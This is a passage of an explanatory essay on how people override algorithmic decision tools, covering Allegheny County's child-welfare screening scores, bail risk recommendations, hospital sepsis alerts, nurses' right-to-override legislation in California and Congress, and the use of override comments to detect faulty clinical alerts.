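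The researchers first had to check that staff used the scores at all, since people who ignored the tool would also appear to resist its errors. They compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool existed, with decisions after its launch, and found that the later decisions followed the scores markedly more closely. They then found that staff were less likely to follow a score that misestimated the risk than a correct one, even when refusing it required a supervisor's approval.

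Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a fuller paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, repeated the analysis with regressions. Staff overrode appropriately in most cases, and in particular avoided missing children whose scores were too low. But they showed a slight automation bias where closing a report required a supervisor's approval. The extra step may have caused this by discouraging some justified refusals, though the study can't prove that.

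Experience seems to have made little difference to this skill. Cheng and Chouldechova used reports from December 2016 to July 2018, for which they had both the shown and the corrected scores. They counted staff as senior if they had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 after. They found no evidence that newer staff were worse at compensating for the fault, although newer staff's decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior staff, which might suggest that they deferred too much.

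A likely reason the staff succeeded is that they had evidence besides the score. They could read the family's actual history, and they had just spoken to the person making the report. The colleague in the benefits office had neither, and saw only the same screen as the first caseworker. A reviewer who receives only a number is unlikely to notice that it comes from a missing record.

The test judges correctness by the tool's own corrected score, which is an important limit. A screener counts as right if she investigates a family that the tool would have scored highly with the proper inputs, whether or not the child was in danger. The results are good evidence that people can catch a malfunction, but it is harder to tell whether they can improve on a tool that is working normally.

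People may also catch errors in one direction only. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study by Bushway and colleagues of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. In violent crime cases, the judges became more lenient when a recommendation was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. Counting the errors those judges resisted would give little information about which defendants benefited.

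### The gap between Black and white children

One fear about the Allegheny tool was that it would repeat racial inequalities in the records it uses. Families who rely on public services leave longer records, and Black families in the county have more contact with those services. Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, screening in every child whose report scored 15 or more and screening out the rest. They used corrected scores, so the database fault does not affect the comparison.

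| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone, hypothetical, August 2016 to May 2018 | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Staff disagreed with the hypothetical tool for more than a third of the children in each group, and in both directions. Of all Black children, 22.3% had reports that staff closed but the tool would have screened in, and 13.1% had reports that staff investigated but the tool would have screened out. For white children, the figures were 17.6% and about 19.5%. (The paper gives 29.5% for the last figure, which does not fit its totals.) Overall, staff investigated far fewer Black children and slightly more white children than the tool would have screened in.

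The same researchers watched and interviewed 13 staff in July 2021 to find out why. Nine thought the tool overrated families with long official records and underrated families without them. In one case, a judge had asked the office to look into a family, and the tool gave the highest possible score of 20. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so a home investigation would achieve nothing. In another case, the score was only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, past truancy and untreated dental problems. She would have closed it if it had included only one or two of these.

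Rittenhouse and her colleagues instead test whether the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children narrowed after the tool arrived. They use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the rate for white children from the change for Black children over the same period. With the figures in the table, this gives (61.8 − 52.5) − (52.8 − 41.2) = −2.3 percentage points. The result can be attributed to the tool only if the two rates would have moved in parallel without it.

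Rittenhouse and colleagues studied more than 90,000 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2020 and also found that the overall gap narrowed slightly, by 2.0 points from 10.9. Among reports with the same risk score, it narrowed by 2.7 points from 5.9, or 46%. It narrowed most among reports with the highest scores, by 8.8 points from 10.6, or 83%.

They dismiss the comparison with the tool acting alone as "purely theoretical", because the county never meant to let it decide. That is fair, but the comparison still indicates what would happen if staff always followed the score. The two sets of results are also compatible. Staff using the tool had a smaller racial gap than either staff before the tool was introduced or the tool alone.

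Cheng and colleagues credit the staff's discretion for the smaller racial gap, but Rittenhouse and her co-authors found the largest improvement at the top of the scale, where the default to investigate made refusal harder. The tool seems to have led staff to investigate more high-scoring white families, whom they had previously been more willing to leave alone. At those scores, the gap probably shrank because staff used less discretion. So an office that wanted equal treatment could not simply encourage more overrides everywhere.

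Fogliato and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change disparities, which is harder to reconcile with Rittenhouse's result. A change of about two points could easily be missed with less data. Two of the Rittenhouse paper's three authors helped build the tool, which they disclose. Their result has some outside support. The county's 2024 review cites an evaluation that the county commissioned from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, which found that the screening gap narrowed by 32%.

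A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions. If the office investigates more white families, the benefit depends on whether those children were in danger. Rittenhouse and her co-authors say they make no claim about this. Cheng and colleagues did measure accuracy, and on their measure the tool alone scored 51.0% and the staff 46.5%.

That measure is crude, however, because it counts an investigation as correct only if the child was later removed from home within two years or reported again within two months. If an investigation led to useful help and the family then had no more trouble, it would count as a mistake. Staff objected to these criteria in the interviews. They were trying to judge whether a child was safe now, for example whether there was food in the house, and a two-year forecast of foster care was little help with that.

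### Judges who override bail recommendations

Bail decisions test human judgement more strictly. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home and on what conditions. Many courts have given judges an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another offence. Judges can generally override any recommendation that comes with the estimate, so nearly all their refusals take effect.

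Simulations suggested that these tools could greatly reduce the number of people in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that studies of actual courts found much smaller reductions or none, largely because judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations.

Some overrides also widened racial gaps. Cheng and Chouldechova describe Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky, where the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants was release without a money bond. Judges overrode this default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties were also more likely to follow the recommendation to release low-risk defendants. Treatment therefore became less equal than before, even though the rule recommended the same treatment for both groups. These overrides changed decisions, but they did not protect the defendants who had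 to find money for a bond.

It is hard to tell whether an individual judge's overrides are mistakes because, as with ICE's detainees, nobody can observe how the people kept in jail would have behaved. Looking only at released defendants doesn't solve this, because a strict judge might release only the safest people and have an excellent record while jailing many others who would also have behaved well.

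Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, use the near-random assignment of cases to bail judges to learn how jailed defendants might have behaved if released. Each judge receives a similar mix of defendants, so a lenient judge releases many people who resemble those a strict judge jails. The lenient judge's results therefore provide information about outcomes that can't be observed for the people the strict judge jailed.

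In an invented example, two judges are assigned defendants who all have the same risk score. One judge releases 60% of them, and 10% of all those assigned to her miss court or are arrested again. The other releases 80%, and the figure is 15%. If the relationship is a straight line, the figure for a judge who released everyone would be 20%. That 20% is an estimate of the risk for the whole group, including people whom both judges kept in jail. The estimate is more reliable when some judges release almost everyone, because the line then extends less far beyond the data.

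With an estimate like this for each score, one can calculate how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed if it had released the same share of people as a particular judge, then compare that figure with the judge's actual results. The release rates need to be equal because a judge could otherwise look better simply by jailing more people.

When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have done, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang offer suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

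This is stronger evidence about the quality of overrides than anything from Allegheny, because it compares overrides with estimated outcomes instead of corrected scores. But the only outcome it covers is pretrial misconduct. A judge might release a slightly riskier defendant because he would lose his job and home if jailed, and the calculation would count this only as a worse prediction. I don't expect such cases to justify random-looking overrides in general, but they are a reason to be careful about calling every override that does worse on this measure a mistake.

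### When an override makes the decision better

A reviewer can make decisions worse even if all her refusals take effect. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and 20 are wrong. The reviewer refuses 10 of the wrong ones, which corrects 10 errors, but she also refuses 16 of the 80 sound ones, which creates 16 new errors. The office ends up with 26 errors instead of 20.

More generally, let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer refuses, and f the share of sound ones that she refuses. If there are only two possible decisions and both kinds of error are equally bad, her overrides reduce the number of errors only when

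p × h > (1 − p) × f

or equivalently when h/f is greater than (1 − p)/p. With 20% wrong recommendations, she must be more than four times as likely to refuse a wrong recommendation as a sound one. In the example she was only two and a half times as likely. If the tool improves until just 5% of its recommendations are wrong, the ratio must exceed 19. Good overriding therefore gets harder as tools get better, even if the reviewer's own judgement stays the same.

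Random overrides have h equal to f, so they help only if the tool is wrong more than half the time. This is why the bail result is so discouraging. It also helps explain why the Allegheny fault was a favourable case for human judgement. Some scores were badly wrong, and staff had access to the records that the tool had failed to read.

If missing a child in serious danger is ten times as bad as investigating a family needlessly, it can make sense to investigate many families who turn out to be fine. But the office should then state that weighting openly and judge its staff by it. Otherwise a supervisor can defend almost any override afterward by saying she was being careful.

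Better outcome data would help, particularly on outcomes that don't depend on the agency's own decisions. Removal from home is a poor measure on its own, because closing a report without an investigation itself makes the child less likely to enter foster care. Hospital records avoid much of this problem. In Larimer County, Colorado, Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether child welfare workers could see an algorithm's score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries and reduced racial disparities, apparently because it let staff concentrate on other important parts of the allegations. The trial is good evidence for giving staff a score, but it does not establish that the particular decisions in which they rejected the score were better.

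### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green thinks governments have been far too confident about what reviewers can do. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, some of them on the Allegheny tool. By human oversight he means a person's judgement about a specific prediction when it appears, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. He argues that most research finds people unable to do what these policies ask of them.

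His second criticism is that if a law allows a risky algorithm as long as a human has the final say, an agency can adopt a bad algorithm and point to the human as a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame a caseworker who had little chance of preventing it. The requirement may leave people less safe than no rule would, because it removes pressure to ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

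Green opposes both banning algorithms and letting them decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. Some systems would fail this test however much oversight they had, for instance because they violate fundamental rights. The agency would publish its case and could use the algorithm only after democratic review and approval.

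Cheng and colleagues reply to him directly, presenting Allegheny as a case where human discretion reduced a racial gap. They warn against generalising broadly from studies of judges and online volunteers. Domain, expertise and organisation all matter, and child welfare staff who have just spoken to a caller are in a different position from volunteers reading a short summary on a website.

This reply shows that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm, but Green argues that they cannot do so reliably. On Cheng and colleagues' own accuracy measure, staff did worse than the tool. The database fault is better evidence against Green, because staff noticed real errors in ordinary work. But a county official could not have known in 2016 that staff would notice them. The good result came from an unplanned study, after the tool was already affecting families.

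The bail evidence supports most of Green's pessimism but suggests that his diagnosis is slightly too general, because one judge in ten does have the ability that oversight policies assume. But defendants cannot choose their judge, and a law that lets every judge override will mostly give that power to judges who use it badly. The finding is useful only if courts can identify what the successful judges do and teach it to the rest, or at least show the rest how their own overrides turned out.

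A practical difficulty with Green's proposal is that convincing evidence about oversight may require using the system first. Laboratory volunteers don't have a supervisor, a caseload or a frightened caller. Larimer County's example suggests that a government could approve a limited trial, randomly vary access to the score, and decide on wider use only after seeing the results. Allegheny chose not to run a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, and published its impact evaluation in April 2019, nearly three years after launch.

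Green's demand for democratic approval has a different purpose. A public vote can settle whether residents accept the use of benefit and health records to score families at all, but it can't establish whether supervisors override the right recommendations. Allegheny went further than many agencies by holding community consultations and commissioning an ethical review, but neither step gave it evidence about overrides before the tool went live.

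### Where the two practices stand

Allegheny County's undated *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the tool as still in use and as a support for professional judgement. The county's 2024 review reports that supervisors override the defaults "regularly" but gives no current rate. The old figure of 39% is not a reliable estimate of the current rate, because the prediction model and the rules for the defaults have both changed. Other places, including Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties, have adopted similar tools, although Oregon stopped using one in 2022 after concerns about its effect on Black families. *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, by Eiermann et al., describes the scores as usually augmenting human judgement instead of replacing it.

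The bail studies also cover past decisions, and only in particular courts. States and counties set their own rules on release and risk scores, so the finding about 90% of judges is not an estimate for American judges today. A court that uses a score now would need to examine its own judges' overrides.

In its 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said it would give call screeners tailored feedback on when their overrides tend to improve or weaken performance. If the county judges performance only by whether staff agreed with the score, staff will learn to stop overriding it. Injury records and a random sample of high-scoring reports that supervisors wanted to close but investigators visited anyway would be a better basis. The visits would burden some families, so the sample should be small, but they would show which of the supervisors' decisions were right.

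## Hospital alerts: permission to override, protection and learning

Supervisors in Allegheny knew they could override their tool, but nurses who work with hospital alerts are often less sure. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was certain the algorithm had not taken his leukaemia into account. But as she understood the hospital's rules, she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved a refusal, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, which put him at some risk of infection and could raise his costs, and the test came back negative.

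The Wall Street Journal reported her account and the hospital's reply in 2023, and Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, summarised both. UC Davis said it recommends steps such as the blood draw but does not require them. It said nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care", and that a nurse who strongly disagrees with an alert should use her clinical judgement and contact the physician.

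Both accounts may be accurate, since the hospital described its policy and Beebe described what she believed it to be. But a nurse can't act on a permission she doesn't know she has. The hospital's wording is also unclear, because "contact the physician" could mean that she should keep the doctor informed or that she needs the doctor's consent. And she can't know in advance what a manager will consider blatant.

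The negative test does not prove the alert was bad. If one flagged patient in ten has sepsis, nine tests in ten should come back negative, and the alert might still save lives. Beebe's better complaint is that she couldn't find out why the alert had fired, so she couldn't check whether the leukaemia explained it.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, refused to give a patient intravenous fluids after a sepsis alert. The patient, an elderly woman, had just arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start the fluids, as the protocol required. He had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not handle the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway, and he refused again. A doctor overheard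 them and ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case.

Hart's refusal was a stop, because he could decline to start this treatment but had no authority to choose another. The doctor then overrode the alert. This worked because a doctor who could change the treatment, and was willing to consider the patient's kidneys, happened to be within earshot. A nurse on a quiet ward at night needs a more dependable arrangement, such as a doctor who must answer within a few minutes and who looks at the patient as well as the alert.

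### What nurses report about refusing

Becker's also reports a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United. In it, 24% said AI had prompted them to make care or staffing choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The last two groups combined, about 16% of all the nurses surveyed, had met a prompt they thought was wrong and could not refuse on their own authority.

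The follow-up answers came from about 250 nurses, so the 17% who could override were only about 43 people. Nobody checked whether the prompts were wrong. The survey also counted nurses instead of alerts, so it can't provide an override rate. National Nurses United is not neutral on AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, describes it as one of the earliest and most forceful union opponents of AI in its members' workplaces. Nurses with a bad experience may also have been more likely to respond.

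In a later survey by the union, 40% of nurses at facilities with automated predictions of outcomes, complications or discharge needs said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). This is weaker evidence of a problem than it may seem, because a nurse who can't edit a score may still be free to act against it, and a hospital has good reason to keep the original score on record.

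TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports on a more recent poll of 202 nurses, conducted in August 2026 by the market research firm Black Book Research. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI. Even if the 202 were a random sample of hospital nurses, the true figure could be from about 31% to 45%. The question was about feelings, so the poll doesn't measure how many nurses had suffered for an override.

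Those feelings had some basis in how hospitals used the data. In the same poll, 71% said that individual activities could be traced to a nurse, and 51% said that managers used AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching. A third were less willing to report a near miss, a mistake that could have hurt a patient but didn't. About half had changed the timing of their documentation or the sequence of care to avoid negative flags. An override rate wouldn't include these changes, because a nurse who avoids triggering an alert has no alert to override.

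Sometimes there may be nobody to ask for an override. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, begins with Susan, a fictional nurse assembled from real nurses' experiences. Susan spends a week trying to find someone on the staff who can override the scheduling software, finds no one, and works a shift she had asked not to work.

The report is based on a small sample. According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 nurses from six states between April and June, then a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United. Nurses said that a scheduling program called Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row and ignored their requests for days off. HCA Healthcare, which uses Timpani in more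 than 130 hospitals, replied that comments from 16 union-affiliated people were not a reasonable way to measure its effects. Wells and Park concede that they can't determine how common these experiences are. The nurses' accounts are still a good reason for a hospital to check whether it has named someone who can change a schedule.

### What protection adds to authority

A nurse's authority determines whether her refusal is valid. Protection from retaliation reduces the risk she takes by refusing, which can change her decision even when her view of the patient stays the same.

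In an invented example, let p be the chance that a flagged patient has sepsis. A needless blood test does the patient harm c, and a missed case does harm L. If only the patient's interests count, the nurse should refuse when

p × L < (1 − p) × c

or equivalently when p is less than c/(c + L). If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless test, she should refuse when the chance of sepsis is below 5%. Now suppose she also fears a penalty D if she refuses and is wrong, and that she weighs it about as heavily as the missed case itself, say 20 times the harm of a needless test. Her threshold becomes c/(c + L + D), which is 1/40, or 2.5%. She will therefore draw blood from a patient with a 4% chance of sepsis, even though he would be better off without the test.

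The distortion is greater for minor conditions. If a missed case is only three times as bad as a needless test, the threshold should be 25%, but the same fear of punishment lowers it to about 4%. So if a hospital justifies strict discipline by the seriousness of sepsis, most of the needless work that discipline causes may come from less important alerts.

A nurse might also fear blame for following an alert that turns out to be wrong, which would push her to refuse too often. Protection therefore needs to cover both following and overriding an alert. It shouldn't cover carelessness, because a nurse who ignores a sound alert without looking at the patient has failed at her job.

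Fear of being penalised may also weaken nurses' judgement over time. Clinicians quoted by Becker's warned that staff who are penalised for overriding will rely more on the algorithm. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, said that newer nurses already often trust the algorithm over their own observations. If they get little practice in disagreeing with alerts, they may do it poorly when one is badly wrong.

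### Three bills on the right to override

The *Right to Override Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, has the most detailed protection. Employers would have to let health professionals override an AI output "in a timely manner" whenever they judge this appropriate for the patient. Timing matters because permission is useless after the blood draw. Employers could not punish anyone for a permitted override, and punishment would include dismissal, worse schedules, missed promotions and bad performance reviews. The bill also applies to staff who make coverage decisions for health insurers.

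California's legislature passed two narrower bills in 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 but vetoed AB 2575. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that AB 1979 requires health facilities, clinics and physicians to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent clinical judgement when AI informs care. Providers also may not use AI for clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. According to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026), the California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, while hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed it as too broad.

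| | Right to Override Act (proposed) | AB 1979 (signed) | AB 2575 (vetoed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority to refuse | Timely override when the professional judges it appropriate | "Reasonable steps" to ensure independent judgement | Written notice that staff may override, in the April 2026 version |
| Protection from retaliation | Yes, for permitted overrides | No specific clause | Yes, for overriding or relying on the output |
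| Data on who overrode | Ban on sharing, with exceptions | No specific clause | No specific clause |
| Staff committee | Yes, with at least as many non-managers as managers | No | No |
| Main enforcement | Federal health and labour departments, and private lawsuits | Medical Board and other professional boards | Labor Commissioner, for retaliation |

AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give a nurse in Beebe's position a stronger argument that the hospital must let her use her own judgment, but no special remedy if a manager later gives her worse shifts. It would not help Susan with her schedule, because it exempts tools for administrative functions such as scheduling. Another new law, SB 947, will help a little from July 2027 by preventing employers from disciplining or dismissing staff on software output alone. A hospital whose system flagged a nurse for frequent overrides would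 therefore need other evidence against her.

#### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Holland & Knight reports that Newsom praised the aims of AB 2575 but considered its "solely based on" standard of evidence impractical. He also thought the labor commissioner, who would handle complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

The first problem came from a concession to the bill's critics. An earlier version barred retaliation based on a worker's override of technology or compliance with it. A coalition of medical, hospital and business associations called the bill overly broad and warned that it would burden long-established tools such as medication safety alerts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April analysis, *AB 2575* (2026), lists the amendments that the bill's author accepted in response. One limited the protection to retaliation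 "based solely on" the override or compliance.

Newsom's objection to that wording is reasonable. Suppose a nurse overrides an alert on Monday, arrives late on Wednesday and loses her preferred shifts on Friday. If her manager cites the lateness, she can hardly prove that the override was the only reason. The U.S. Senate bill avoids this problem by borrowing its burdens of proof from a law that protects airline whistleblowers. Under that law, a worker must show that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

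His point about expertise is harder to answer. A labour official can investigate whether a manager acted out of irritation, but the manager will probably reply that the override was bad care. AB 2575 preserved each worker's duty to meet the applicable standard of care, so the official would sometimes have to decide what that standard required. The federal bill has the same weakness because it sends retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor. A better design might have the labour official judge the motive and a clinician from another hospital assess the care.

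AB 2575 would also have barred a hospital or developer from arguing, after an injury, that a worker's failure to override was a "superseding cause", meaning an event that breaks the chain of responsibility. The April version still let a defendant present evidence that the worker shared the fault. National Nurses United supported the ban as a way to stop companies from scapegoating workers. It would have addressed part of Green's worry that a human reviewer mainly serves to absorb blame. It would also have given hospitals a financial reason to fix bad alerts rather than rely on nurses to catch them.

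#### Hiding names without losing the lesson

In the federal bill, "override data" covers any record of whether someone followed or departed from an AI output, including audit logs. Employers would have to prohibit the sharing of such data about a particular professional, or about a group so small that its members could be identified. They could still disclose it when informing a patient about a decision in the patient's own care, and in legal cases about malpractice, negligence or other violations of law.

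This would make it difficult for a manager to rank nurses by how often they disagree with the software. Hospitals could still review the AI's performance. The committee would include any union that represents the staff and would meet at least quarterly. The employer would have to review its findings, along with other feedback on outputs that need frequent overrides. A list of the 20 alerts that nurses most often refuse contains no names and is probably more useful than a list of the 20 nurses who refuse most often.

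The rule might also block useful feedback. Allegheny planned to tell individual call screeners when their overrides tended to help. A nurse educator who wanted to do the same in a hospital would need data about a particular nurse. The bill does not define "sharing", so it might allow the software to send a report only to the nurse herself. If Congress takes the bill up again, it should explicitly allow such reports, because a nurse who never learns how her refusals turned out will find it hard to improve them.

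### Override comments as a fault detector

Protection makes it safer to refuse a bad alert, but the next nurse will receive the same alert unless somebody repairs it. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, concluded from a case series and survey that faults in these systems are widespread and often persist for long periods. Common causes include software upgrades, changes to codes in the records, and rules edited or disabled by accident.

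The faults can be ordinary. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives several examples. One alert was meant to make hospital staff check a new patient's home medications, but it also fired when an outpatient provider opened the record. Another asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because of an old diagnosis such as depression, regardless of why the patient had been admitted this time.

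Clinicians often explain what is wrong with a faulty alert in the box where they give a reason for overriding it, but their comments may go unread for a long time. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* describes 68 cases of faulty alerts that researchers at Partners HealthCare collected from American institutions. Users most often reported the faults through ordinary channels such as the help desk. Five cases were found only because a student reviewing overrides happened to notice odd comments.

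Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, turned this accident into a method. For every alert rule in their database with at least 10 override comments, they read a sample of the comments and classified the rule as broken, working but improvable, or not broken. They then tested three automatic ways of ranking the rules to help staff find the broken ones. The first counted comments. The second searched the comments for a list of words that clinicians tend to use when annoyed. The third was a naive Bayes classifier, a statistical program that learns from a sample of comments which words are typical of each category.

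A naive Bayes classifier adjusts odds. Suppose the word "wrong" appears in 10% of comments on broken rules and 2% of comments on working ones. If a comment contains that word, the odds that the rule is broken become five times higher. The program adjusts the odds for every other word in the same way, treating the words as independent. They aren't, since "wrong" and "patient" often appear together, but the ranking can still be good enough to decide which alerts a person should examine first.

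Aaron and colleagues concluded that override comments are a rich source of information about broken alerts, and recommended that hospitals regularly monitor all the comments if possible. Their study examined rules that people had written, such as "warn if the patient takes both of these drugs". Their classification relied on the comments, so it could miss a broken rule that nobody had complained about clearly.

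Comments only help if people write them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides in two Saudi Arabian hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them. They chose "physician approved override" from a menu for another 43.3%, which shows who took responsibility but not what was wrong with the alert. They typed their own words for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as a single letter, leaving roughly one intelligible comment per thousand overrides.

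Better menus of override reasons would help. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some of the available reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many others committed the clinician to a later action, such as ordering a test, which the clinician then had to remember. Other users often could not see the reason. So a doctor might override an alert expecting a colleague to monitor the patient, and the colleague might never find out.

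#### From a comment to a repair

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee developed a program called Clickbusters to act on this kind of information. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes its ten-step process. Staff examine data on the alert and the clinical evidence behind it, look for improvements, and discuss them with the people affected. They then make the changes in a test version of the records system, test them and evaluate the results. Vanderbilt has more than 80 physicians trained to build such tools, so people who understand the medicine can also change the software.

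Including clinical evidence is important because a hospital that removed every unpopular alert would repeat ICE's mistake of treating agreement as the goal. Clinicians may dislike a reminder because it is wrong or because it requires ten minutes of tedious but valuable work. An angry comment is a reason to investigate, and the hospital should use the findings to decide what to do with the alert.

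Vanderbilt's researchers have since tried language models at two stages of this work. In the ChatGPT study, they used seven alerts for which specialists had already suggested improvements, including one that warns against giving live vaccines to patients with weak immune systems. This let them compare the model's suggestions with human ones. In *Why do users override alerts?*, they used a language model to summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts from September 2022 to September 2023.

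Summaries would save a lot of reading, but sampling can miss a rare and serious complaint. When an alert had more than 500 comments, the researchers drew 500 at random. If five of an alert's 2,000 comments described a fault that endangers children, a sample of 500 would have about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of missing all five. The researchers also excluded alerts with fewer than 20 comments, so the method would not detect a dangerous fault in a rarely used alert. A hospital could reduce both risks by having software search all comments for words such as "dangerous" before sampling.

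### When clinicians refuse most alerts

Clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts, according to earlier research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Many of these overrides are justified, but some have preceded medication errors and deaths. A high override rate could mean that the alerts are poor or that clinicians have stopped reading them.

The number of alerts makes both explanations plausible. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites one large health system where pop-up alerts fired 53,106 times a month on the wards and took up about 71 hours of staff time, or just under five seconds per alert. In that time, a clinician can dismiss an obviously irrelevant warning but can't check a patient's kidney function.

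Two invented hospitals can have the same override rate for opposite reasons:

| Per 1,000 alerts | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong alerts | 900 | 500 |
| Wrong alerts refused | 882 | 450 |
| Sound alerts | 100 | 500 |
| Sound alerts refused | 18 | 450 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |

Clinicians at Hospital A are good at telling wrong alerts from sound ones. They refuse 98% of the wrong alerts and 18% of the sound ones, so the hospital should repair or remove the alert. Clinicians at Hospital B refuse 90% of both kinds, so the content of the alert doesn't affect what they do. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* cites earlier research that links low acceptance to repeated inappropriate alerts, so these clinicians may have learned to click through warnings because so many used to be useless. Training them to read every alert carefully will probably fail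 until most alerts are worth reading.

A real hospital that wants to know which hospital it resembles should first check what its software counts as an override. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, or 59.6%. But in 650 of those overrides, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These clinicians had postponed a decision, and the hospital would have to check later records to find out whether they ever made it.

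The hospital can then take a random sample of alerts, including accepted ones, and ask experienced clinicians to judge from the chart whether each alert was sound. These reviewers should see what was known at the time but not how the first clinician responded. The hospital can then calculate how often clinicians refuse wrong alerts and how often they refuse sound ones.

Clues that take less work to gather can help decide where to look first. If almost everyone refuses one alert but accepts others, the alert is probably at fault. If one doctor refuses everything while colleagues on the same ward do not, that doctor probably needs attention. A sudden jump in refusals after a software upgrade suggests a technical fault, much as the one-day change in June 2017 pointed to ICE's new software.

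Differences in override rates between patients are also informative, though harder to interpret. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, doctors at an academic emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts. They overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill. Senior faculty overrode 55.9% of alerts and residents 64.2%. Both patterns remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Doctors may have read alerts more carefully when more was at stake, or the alerts may have been more accurate for very sick patients. Under either explanation, it is unlikely that doctors clicked through every alert without looking.

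### AI alerts and the patients they miss

Alerts based on machine learning are harder to fix than alerts based on written rules. A programmer can add an exception to a rule that wrongly fires for outpatients. But if a sepsis model gives a leukaemia patient a high score, a programmer can't use a clinician's comment that "he has leukaemia" to find a line of code to change. The hospital can raise the score needed for an alert, but then it will miss more real cases. It can also retrain the model, or ask the supplier to, but then it has to test the whole model again.

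A system can account for a likely objection before it sends an alert. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes a model that monitors more than 150 variables for each emergency patient and sends no alert if another condition explains the pattern with higher confidence. In principle this addresses Beebe's complaint, but a leukaemia patient can also have sepsis, so a hospital would need to check that the model does not suppress alerts for people with both.

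Sometimes the best response to poor alerts is to stop using the device. In 2023, UC Davis gave bone marrow transplant patients the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe, who was also a union representative, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients much faster. The hospital stopped using it after about a year. UC Davis said that it had run the sensor alongside its existing monitors and found no clear advantage. The nurses' objections may have contributed to the decision, but the comparison gave the hospital evidence that complaints alone could not have provided.

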